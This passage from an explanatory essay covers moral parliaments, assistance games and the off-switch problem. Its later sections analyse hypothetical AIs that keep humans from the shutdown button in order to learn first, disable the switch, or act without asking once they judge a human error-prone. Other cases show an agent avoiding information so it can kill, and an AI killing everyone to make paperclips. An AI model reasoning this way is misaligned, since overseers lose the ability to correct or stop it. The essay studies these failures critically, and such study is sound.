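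Blackmail is harder to rule out. One commenter in the 2014 thread thought the main difficulty was designing delegates that don't negotiate quite like real agents, so that none would threaten to adopt a terrible policy to gain leverage. It helps to fix in advance what happens if the delegates don't agree, because a threat works by making that outcome worse. In the market version, though, a delegate could threaten to spend her share on something the others hate, so Jane would need a rule that each delegate spend her share only on what her theory recommends.

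### Selling votes in a small universe

In 2014, the forum writer Wei Dai posed an awkward puzzle about bargaining. A total utilitarian and an egoist don't know whether the universe is large enough to support practically unlimited computation or can support only a finite amount. The utilitarian cares far more about what happens if the universe is large, because many more happy minds could exist in it, so he would gladly promise the egoist a million dollars if it turns out to be small in return for $100,000 if it turns out to be large.

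Delegates could make the same trade with votes. Suppose the utilitarian and egoist delegates have 50 seats each, and large and small universes are equally likely. A seat is worth 100 to the utilitarians in a large universe and 1 in a small one, while it is worth 1 to the egoists in either. The utilitarians offer all their seats in the small universe for ten of the egoists' seats in the large one.

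| | Utilitarian seats if large | Utilitarian seats if small | Expected value to utilitarians | Expected value to egoists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 | 50 | 2,525 | 50 |
| Trade | 60 | 0 | 3,000 | 70 |

Both sides gain, so they make the deal. Then physicists find that the universe is small. The agent still has 50% credence in utilitarianism, but the utilitarian delegates have no seats left, so she must live as an egoist. Dai thought anyone who had once expected unlimited computation was in roughly this position, since the best cosmological estimates had come to favor a finite amount. Their delegates who cared about vast futures would already have sold their influence over the universe we seem to live in.

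Forbidding such trades also has a drawback. Dai pointed out that the agent may then make choices that are worse on every theory she takes seriously. He later called the puzzle a central open problem for the parliament and complained that philosophers had barely discussed it.

The puzzle came up again in the comments on Plant's (2022) essay about internal bargaining, *Wheeling and dealing*. A commenter replied that an agent should honor only the contracts the delegates *would* have made if they had known what she knows now, not the ones they made on old evidence. Delegates who knew that the universe was small would have no use for seats in a large one, so the utilitarians would keep their 50 seats.

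The reply restores the utilitarians' seats by giving up the benefit of the trade. If the universe is large, the egoists can likewise say that on present evidence they would never have sold. Neither deal holds, and both groups return to the lower expected values in the first row. That loss may be acceptable to someone who wants her present credences to determine how she acts, but it weakens a main argument for bargaining, that delegates find deals that are improvements by every theory's standards.

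### Theories that vote on trolleys

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built a working system in which moral theories voted on what an artificial agent should do. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the highest total score. The agents acted in a simple grid of squares containing versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it toward a bystander. A utilitarian score counted everyone harmed, and a deontological score counted only those the agent actively harmed. The designers set the credence, or degree of belief, assigned to each theory.

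In their first method, "Nash voting", each theory had its own voter, which learned to vote through training. All voters received the same budget and spent it on votes for or against the available actions. The system weighted the votes by credence, and the agent took the action with the highest total. The voters didn't negotiate. The name refers to a different idea of Nash's, an equilibrium among competitors.

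When the agent faced a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many people were on the track. Each voter did best by spending its whole budget, even on a slight preference. The result improved somewhat when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and the voters didn't know the stakes of the second, because they saved some of their budget when the first problem was minor. This fits Newberry and Ord's advice to bundle decisions.

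Another version offered a compromise:

| | Push a large man onto the track | Divert the trolley into two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −(number on the track) |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When a large crowd is on the track, diverting the trolley is nearly the best option under both theories. Nash voting almost never chose to divert it, because the voter for the theory with slightly more credence could impose its favorite option. Compromises occasionally appeared when the voters trained without knowing which opposing theory they faced.

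The second method, "variance voting", removed strategy. It divided each theory's scores by their typical spread and averaged the results, weighted by credence, much as the LessWrong commenter had suggested in 2014. This readily produced the compromise when the two credences were similar, but it failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that harmed a great many people. Neither theory favored pressing the button, but adding it often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

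This happens because doomsday scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and only −10 on the deontological one. In a simplified case where the trolley always threatens five people, the agent diverts it once its credence in utilitarianism passes 50%. Adding the button raises that threshold to about 89%, because the huge utilitarian loss shrinks every other utilitarian difference, which is Abdullah's problem again. Nash voting avoided this problem in the experiment, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that it violated Arrow's other condition and could choose an action that every theory ranked below an alternative.

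They did not test whether a voter might learn to create high-stakes situations for its rivals, so that the rivals would exhaust their budgets and lose later votes. That would be a version of the blackmail that worried the LessWrong readers, and it would arise from training without anyone programming a threat. The experiments are good evidence about how these voting rules behave, but people wrote all the moral scores by hand. In a realistic setting, an agent would have to recognize harm, intent and broken promises before any theory could score them.

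### Parliaments of language models

Language models can respond to moral questions in ordinary words, so they offered an alternative to writing scores by hand. In 2023, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler proposed an "automated moral parliament" with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate would consist of three models. One would write an answer to a moral question, another would edit the other delegates' answers to fit its delegate's theory, and the third would score the results from 0 to 1. The parliament would choose the answer with the highest total score, weighted by credence in each theory.

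Training would reward the editing models for satisfying the other theories as well as their own, so any compromise would happen during editing. The final step is an ordinary weighted average. It puts all three theories on one scale from 0 to 1, so the design, unlike Bostrom's parliament, does not avoid intertheoretic comparison.

Ouwerx and colleagues built and tested only the scoring part. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 example answers with human scores for each theory, then had them score 20 new answers. As a baseline, the same chatbots gave each answer one overall moral score without seeing the examples. Total squared error fell from 4.60 to 2.98 for Claude, from 12.23 to 3.39 for Bard and from 10.6 to 3.78 for ChatGPT.

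This is weak evidence for a parliament. The chatbots with separate scores for each theory had also seen 40 examples, which may account for the improvement. Giving each of the 20 test answers a single score, the average of its three human scores, would have produced an error of about 2.8, lower than any chatbot's. The test therefore doesn't show that three scores work better than one, and it involved no negotiation.

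In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) would use a parliament for another purpose. They worry that a powerful AI might abandon the values its makers gave it if it became convinced that natural selection shaped human values without regard to moral truth. They propose giving power to a group of AIs with very different outlooks that can act only when a majority, or perhaps every member, agrees. An argument that misleads one member may not mislead the rest, and humans can replace members if the group is too cautious.

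This parliament is meant to guard against error, not to represent each moral theory fairly. Seats need not be proportional to credence, and under a consensus rule any member can block action. Kira would eat nothing under that rule if her delegates approved only what their own theories permit, because each of the three dishes is wrong according to at least one theory. Dale and Saad accept such inaction because they think a powerful AI's failure to act is usually easier to correct than a catastrophic action. They concede that this isn't true in combat or on a highway.

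The protection depends on how independent the members are. If each of three members has a 10% chance of falling for a bad argument, all three will fall for it one time in a thousand if their chances are independent, but one time in ten if they share the same weakness. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' design, training data and instructions. They are wary of letting members debate and make deals before voting, because this could lead to groupthink or collusion, though deals are central to Bostrom's version.

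The writers described a small test but did not report running it. Three copies of GPT-4 would play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. They would receive fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to any moral facts. They would then vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. The parliament passes if at least one member votes against. A unanimous vote to kill would show that this version was unsafe, but a single dissent would be weak evidence of how the members would respond to an argument that exploited a weakness they shared as copies of one model.

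## How does Russell's uncertainty about preferences differ from moral uncertainty?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what the people they serve want. A machine can reduce this uncertainty by watching people or asking them. A moral parliament divides power among moral theories that philosophers may never decide between. Human behavior is much better evidence about preferences than about morality, and Russell's argument that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off relies on that evidence. Some alignment writers call uncertainty about preferences moral uncertainty too, because in both cases an agent spreads its credence over several accounts of what is good.

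### From value learners to assistance games

In *Learning what to value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that an AI built to maximize a reward signal would often pursue goals that conflict with people's. He proposed giving it a set of possible utility functions and a probability for each, and having it revise those probabilities as evidence came in. Bostrom discussed this approach, "value learning", in chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI that must realize the values described on a sheet of paper inside a sealed envelope.

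Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied an agent of this kind, which picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u P(u is correct | w) × u(w).

For each possible world (w), the agent averages the candidate utility functions (u), weighted by how likely each is to be correct in that world. It then averages over the possible worlds, given its evidence (e). The agent is hedging, as in Bostrom's utility mixture, except that the weights change as it learns. Armstrong adds that the agent might remain unsure even with all the relevant evidence, and he calls this remaining doubt moral uncertainty.

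Unlike an agent with a fixed mixture of values, one that learns its values may try to influence what it learns. Suppose an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and has 50% credence that only cakes have value and 50% that only deaths do. If it acts now, it will kill, because three deaths have an expected value of 1.5 and one cake has 0.5. If it can ask its programmers first, it will, because following their answer has an expected value of 2, the average of one cake and three deaths. But if it can predict that they will answer "cake", asking has an expected value of only 1, so by its current credences it does better to stay ignorant and kill. Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action shift the agent's credences in a direction it can predict, so an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already favor cake.

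In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the human an active part in the robot's learning. In their model, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows those preferences, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over them. This gives the robot a reason to learn the preferences and the human a reason to teach them.

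Russell, one of the paper's authors, works through an example in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). A woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. But the robot would infer that she wants staples and make 90 more, bringing the total to $46.92. If she instead makes one of each, giving up two cents to show that she is nearly indifferent, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is $51.00.

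Early assistance games had around ten or fewer possible settings of the human's preferences. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a method for a game with about 10^400 possible settings. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn, over many rounds, to earn at least about 63% of what the best joint plan would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

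### Booking the hotel

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) uses a hotel booking to explain why such a robot would accept a veto. Robbie the robot must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Harriet. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, and not booking is worth 0. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average.

Robbie could instead propose the booking and let Harriet decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out the calculation. There is a 60% chance that she would benefit, in which case she approves and gains 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because she avoids a 40% chance of a booking she would dislike, which would leave her 20 worse off on average.

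Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved the general result in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human switch it off. If the human stops the plan exactly when it would be bad for her, announcing it is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is confident, though the benefit is smaller. If the hotel's value is uniform between −10 and 90, booking at once has an expected value of 40 and asking has an expected value of 40.5.

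The result assumes that Harriet has a definite value for the booking, knows whether it is positive, and answers accordingly. It also assumes that Robbie hears her correctly, and that asking carries no penalty and doesn't change her preferences. Robbie would have no reason to ask if it thought her answers were random, or to tolerate her mistakes if it were certain what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

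Designers also cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because the robot would defer readily but would not know which plans were worth proposing.

### What Harriet's answer is evidence of

In the hotel example, Harriet's veto settles the question because Robbie's goal is to satisfy her preferences, but it would not settle whether deontology is true. A preference learner in sixteenth-century Paris could have correctly discovered that people enjoyed burning cats. That discovery would have been poor evidence about ethics. The difference is smaller if what is right depends on what people would want after reflection, but a machine would still have to work out how reflection would change their preferences.

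Russell argues that a machine only has to predict what others prefer, so it doesn't need one correct value system. This is his reply to people who object that no such system can exist because cultures and individuals have different values. For example, a robot in a vegetarian household will avoid cooking meat there without becoming a vegetarian itself. If the neighbors borrow it for a dinner party, it will cook meat for them with its owner's permission.

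Preferences are hard to predict. When the Go champion Lee Sedol made a losing move against the program AlphaGo, he wanted to win but had failed to find a better move. A machine therefore needs a theory of human error to infer his preferences from his play. People can also be unsure of their own preferences. Russell had not tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage, so he did not know whether he would like it. He could find out by eating some, but no such experiment would tell him whether total or average utilitarianism is correct.

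The two problems also differ in how much they depend on a common scale. In the hotel example, every number from −40 to 60 measures Harriet's utility, so Robbie can average them. An agent choosing between moral theories has no such shared unit. This is called the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and preference learners can have it too. Armstrong's agent kills because one death on one utility function counts as much as one cake on the other. If the designer counted deaths in groups of three, the agent would be indifferent.

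A reliable veto removes much of the difficulty, because Harriet's decision gives her either the booking's value or zero, whichever is higher. Asking would still be better if all the good outcomes were multiplied by ten. But the scale matters once she can make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, which is more than 10 as long as ε is below about 31%. With the good outcomes multiplied by ten, the limit falls to about 4%, because she now loses much more by mistakenly refusing a good booking.

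A morally uncertain machine has no one to ask who can always tell right from wrong. If it did, every moral theory would likewise give it a reason to defer to that person, and it wouldn't need to compare the theories.

### Alice and Bob

A robot that serves several people has to combine their preferences. Russell considers a robot loyal only to its owner, but sees a problem if the owner cares nothing for anyone else. The Overcoming Bias book review *Russell's Human Compatible* criticizes his refusal to allow loyal AIs.

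In his own example, Robbie serves Alice and Bob and maximizes the sum of their utilities. Each person's utility is his or her own well-being plus some multiple of the other's. If *a* and *b* stand for Alice's and Bob's well-being, the sum is

(1 + Bob's concern for Alice) × a + (1 + Alice's concern for Bob) × b.

Suppose Bob's concern for Alice is 0.5 and she has none for him. Robbie then gives Alice's well-being a weight of 1.5 and Bob's a weight of 1, so Alice, who is selfish, gets more help because Bob is kind. Russell recognizes that this may look unfair, but points out that Bob, as modeled, is happy with the result.

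If Alice is malicious and her concern for Bob is −0.5, Bob's weight falls to 0.5. If her concern were below −1, Robbie would raise the total by making Bob worse off. Following the economist John Harsanyi, Russell thinks designers could reasonably ignore malice, which would restore Bob's weight to 1. He is more hesitant about ignoring envy and pride, which have similar effects but are very common and may be closely connected to self-esteem.

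How to combine different people's preferences is a moral question. Robbie could know everything about what Alice and Bob want and still not know whether to add their utilities, give priority to whoever is worse off, or discount malicious preferences. Adding utilities also assumes that they can be measured on a common scale across people, just as expected choiceworthiness assumes a common scale across moral theories. Designers who build in preference uncertainty therefore still have to choose a rule for combining preferences without knowing which moral theory is correct.

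Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities is that, if people agree on the probabilities of future events, any policy that can't be improved for one person without hurting another maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. The argument doesn't determine the weights. If people disagree about the probabilities, the weights should also shift toward those whose predictions come true, according to a result by Critch, Russell and Desai in the Future of Life Institute slides. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, Bob thinks there is a 20% chance, and they start with equal weights. Both would welcome an arrangement in which Alice counts four times as much as Bob if it rains and Bob counts four times as much as Alice if it doesn't. Whoever predicted wrongly would then lose most of their influence, much as the utilitarian delegates did in Wei Dai's puzzle when the universe turned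 out to be small.

People may also hide what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) extends the model to many humans with different goals and applies impossibility theorems from voting theory. It warns that people may act strategically, which makes their preferences harder for the robot to learn. A moral parliament can avoid this problem because its delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they are honest.

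### Learning first and acting later

Yudkowsky's main objection concerns the off switch, and it applies even with a single human. He sets it out in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. In the entry, he uses "moral uncertainty" to mean an AI's uncertainty about its own utility function.

The AI begins with three candidates, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and gives each a probability of one third. No outcome is close to the best on all three. The AI also believes that humans act on roughly the right values, so if U₂ is correct, for example, they will score fairly well on U₂ if the AI leaves them alone. It starts to pursue U₁ and sees its programmers walking toward the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and divides its credence equally between the other two.

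The AI could now pursue one candidate, pursue the average of U₂ and U₃, or shut down and leave matters to the humans. It prefers to shut down when

½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(h₂) + ½U₃(h₃),

where *m* is the outcome it would reach by maximizing the average, and h₂ and h₃ are the outcomes humans would reach if U₂ or U₃ were correct. Some made-up scores show how this works. Assume that the AI can score 100 on either function by devoting everything to it, and that humans would score 60 on the correct one.

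| Policy | If U₂ is correct | If U₃ is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pursuing U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursue U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pursue U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Divide resources equally | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down and let humans act | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then act | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the last row, the AI shuts down because humans know which goal to pursue, even though they are less capable than it is. Its reason to shut down grows with the number of candidate goals. With 20 equally likely and incompatible goals, a guess would be worth only 5, so shutting down would be better if humans scored anything above 5.

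In the last row, the AI no longer has that reason, because it can find out what humans know and doesn't need them to act on it. Even if it hasn't learned this yet, expecting to be able to learn it later gives it a reason to keep humans away from the button now.

If designers made the AI believe that it couldn't learn which utility function is correct, they would remove its reason to defer to humans. It deferred only because it thought human behavior depended on the correct function, in which case it could learn about that function by watching humans. If no observation could help, the AI would average over the remaining candidates and act as if it had one fixed utility function. Uncertainty about moral theories could easily end this way, since the AI might find no evidence to decide between them and no reason to think humans knew better.

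The off-switch theorem doesn't rule out this behavior, because it assumes that Harriet's decision is Robbie's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. In the hotel example, suppose Harriet answers wrongly 10% of the time and Robbie could learn exactly what she wants from her old messages. Asking her would be worth 15.4, while reading the messages and acting on them would be worth 18.

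### The right answer has to be a candidate

If the AI in the table is right about all its scores, humans should be glad that it refuses to shut down, since they get 95 instead of 60. The danger is that none of its candidates is what people really want. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that thinks humans want the universe filled with paperclips in their favorite color. It asks which color, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI has resolved all its uncertainty, but it never considered that people might not want paperclips.

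Russell replied to the post that this could happen only if the designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He would start the AI with weak assumptions and let it converge gradually while it acted cautiously and asked permission. Even if its final utility function gave people only 99.9% of what they could have had, he argued, they would probably be far better off than without the AI. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating once more evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expected that, under any learning rule people know how to write down, the AI would still be far from human values at that point. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing would correct.

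Ivan Vendrov, who doesn't think the objection is strong, made a similar point on the Alignment Forum. He assumed that the AI's candidates included the true human utility function, and considered an AI that believes shutting down would be bad by human standards. If the AI is right, people have no reason to want it shut down, and if it is wrong, it has made a kind of mistake that almost any approach to alignment is vulnerable to. He worried more that developers would select AIs for their ability to get things done and neglect whether their beliefs are accurate.

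In a comment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why others still find the objection important. They doubt that anyone can write a learning procedure that reaches the right values even with unlimited data, so they want an AI that accepts correction when the procedure fails. Uncertainty about utility doesn't provide this, because an AI that has learned all it can will act on whatever it has concluded. Christiano thought one could still be hopeful if AI would take a long time to reach that stage. He understood from a discussion with Russell that cognitive science might keep up with AI, so designers would always have a good enough model of human preferences.

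Vendrov's argument follows from its assumption, but people want an off switch largely in case that assumption is false. Another commenter argued that if designers had a starting point from which an AI could reliably learn human preferences, they could do the learning first and inspect the results before giving them to a superintelligence.

Neth finds that deference can fail even when the AI has no other source of information and the true preferences are among its candidates. Harriet might give a wrong answer because she misspeaks, lies or deceives herself. In the version where the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, asking her first is worth only 0.5 more than booking without asking. Each percentage point of error in her answers lowers the value of asking by about 0.4, so Robbie will book without asking once it thinks she errs more than about 1.2% of the time. The more confident Robbie is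 that the booking is good, the lower the error rate at which it stops deferring.

Robbie may still be willing to listen to Harriet. If it expects her to err 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer while being free to ignore it is worth exactly 40, because Robbie would book regardless of her answer. An AI can therefore value information about human preferences and still refuse to be bound by a human decision.

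The AI might not even value the information. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that real AIs may not meet these conditions. Exact updating is often computationally intractable, and an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it.

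Neth accepts that it is reasonable for Robbie to overrule Harriet when she is probably mistaken, if Robbie's initial beliefs about her preferences are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people from a designer's errors. In Neth's variation on an example from *Human Compatible*, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The robot will go ahead without asking if it is confident enough that people would approve and suspects that their answers might mislead it.
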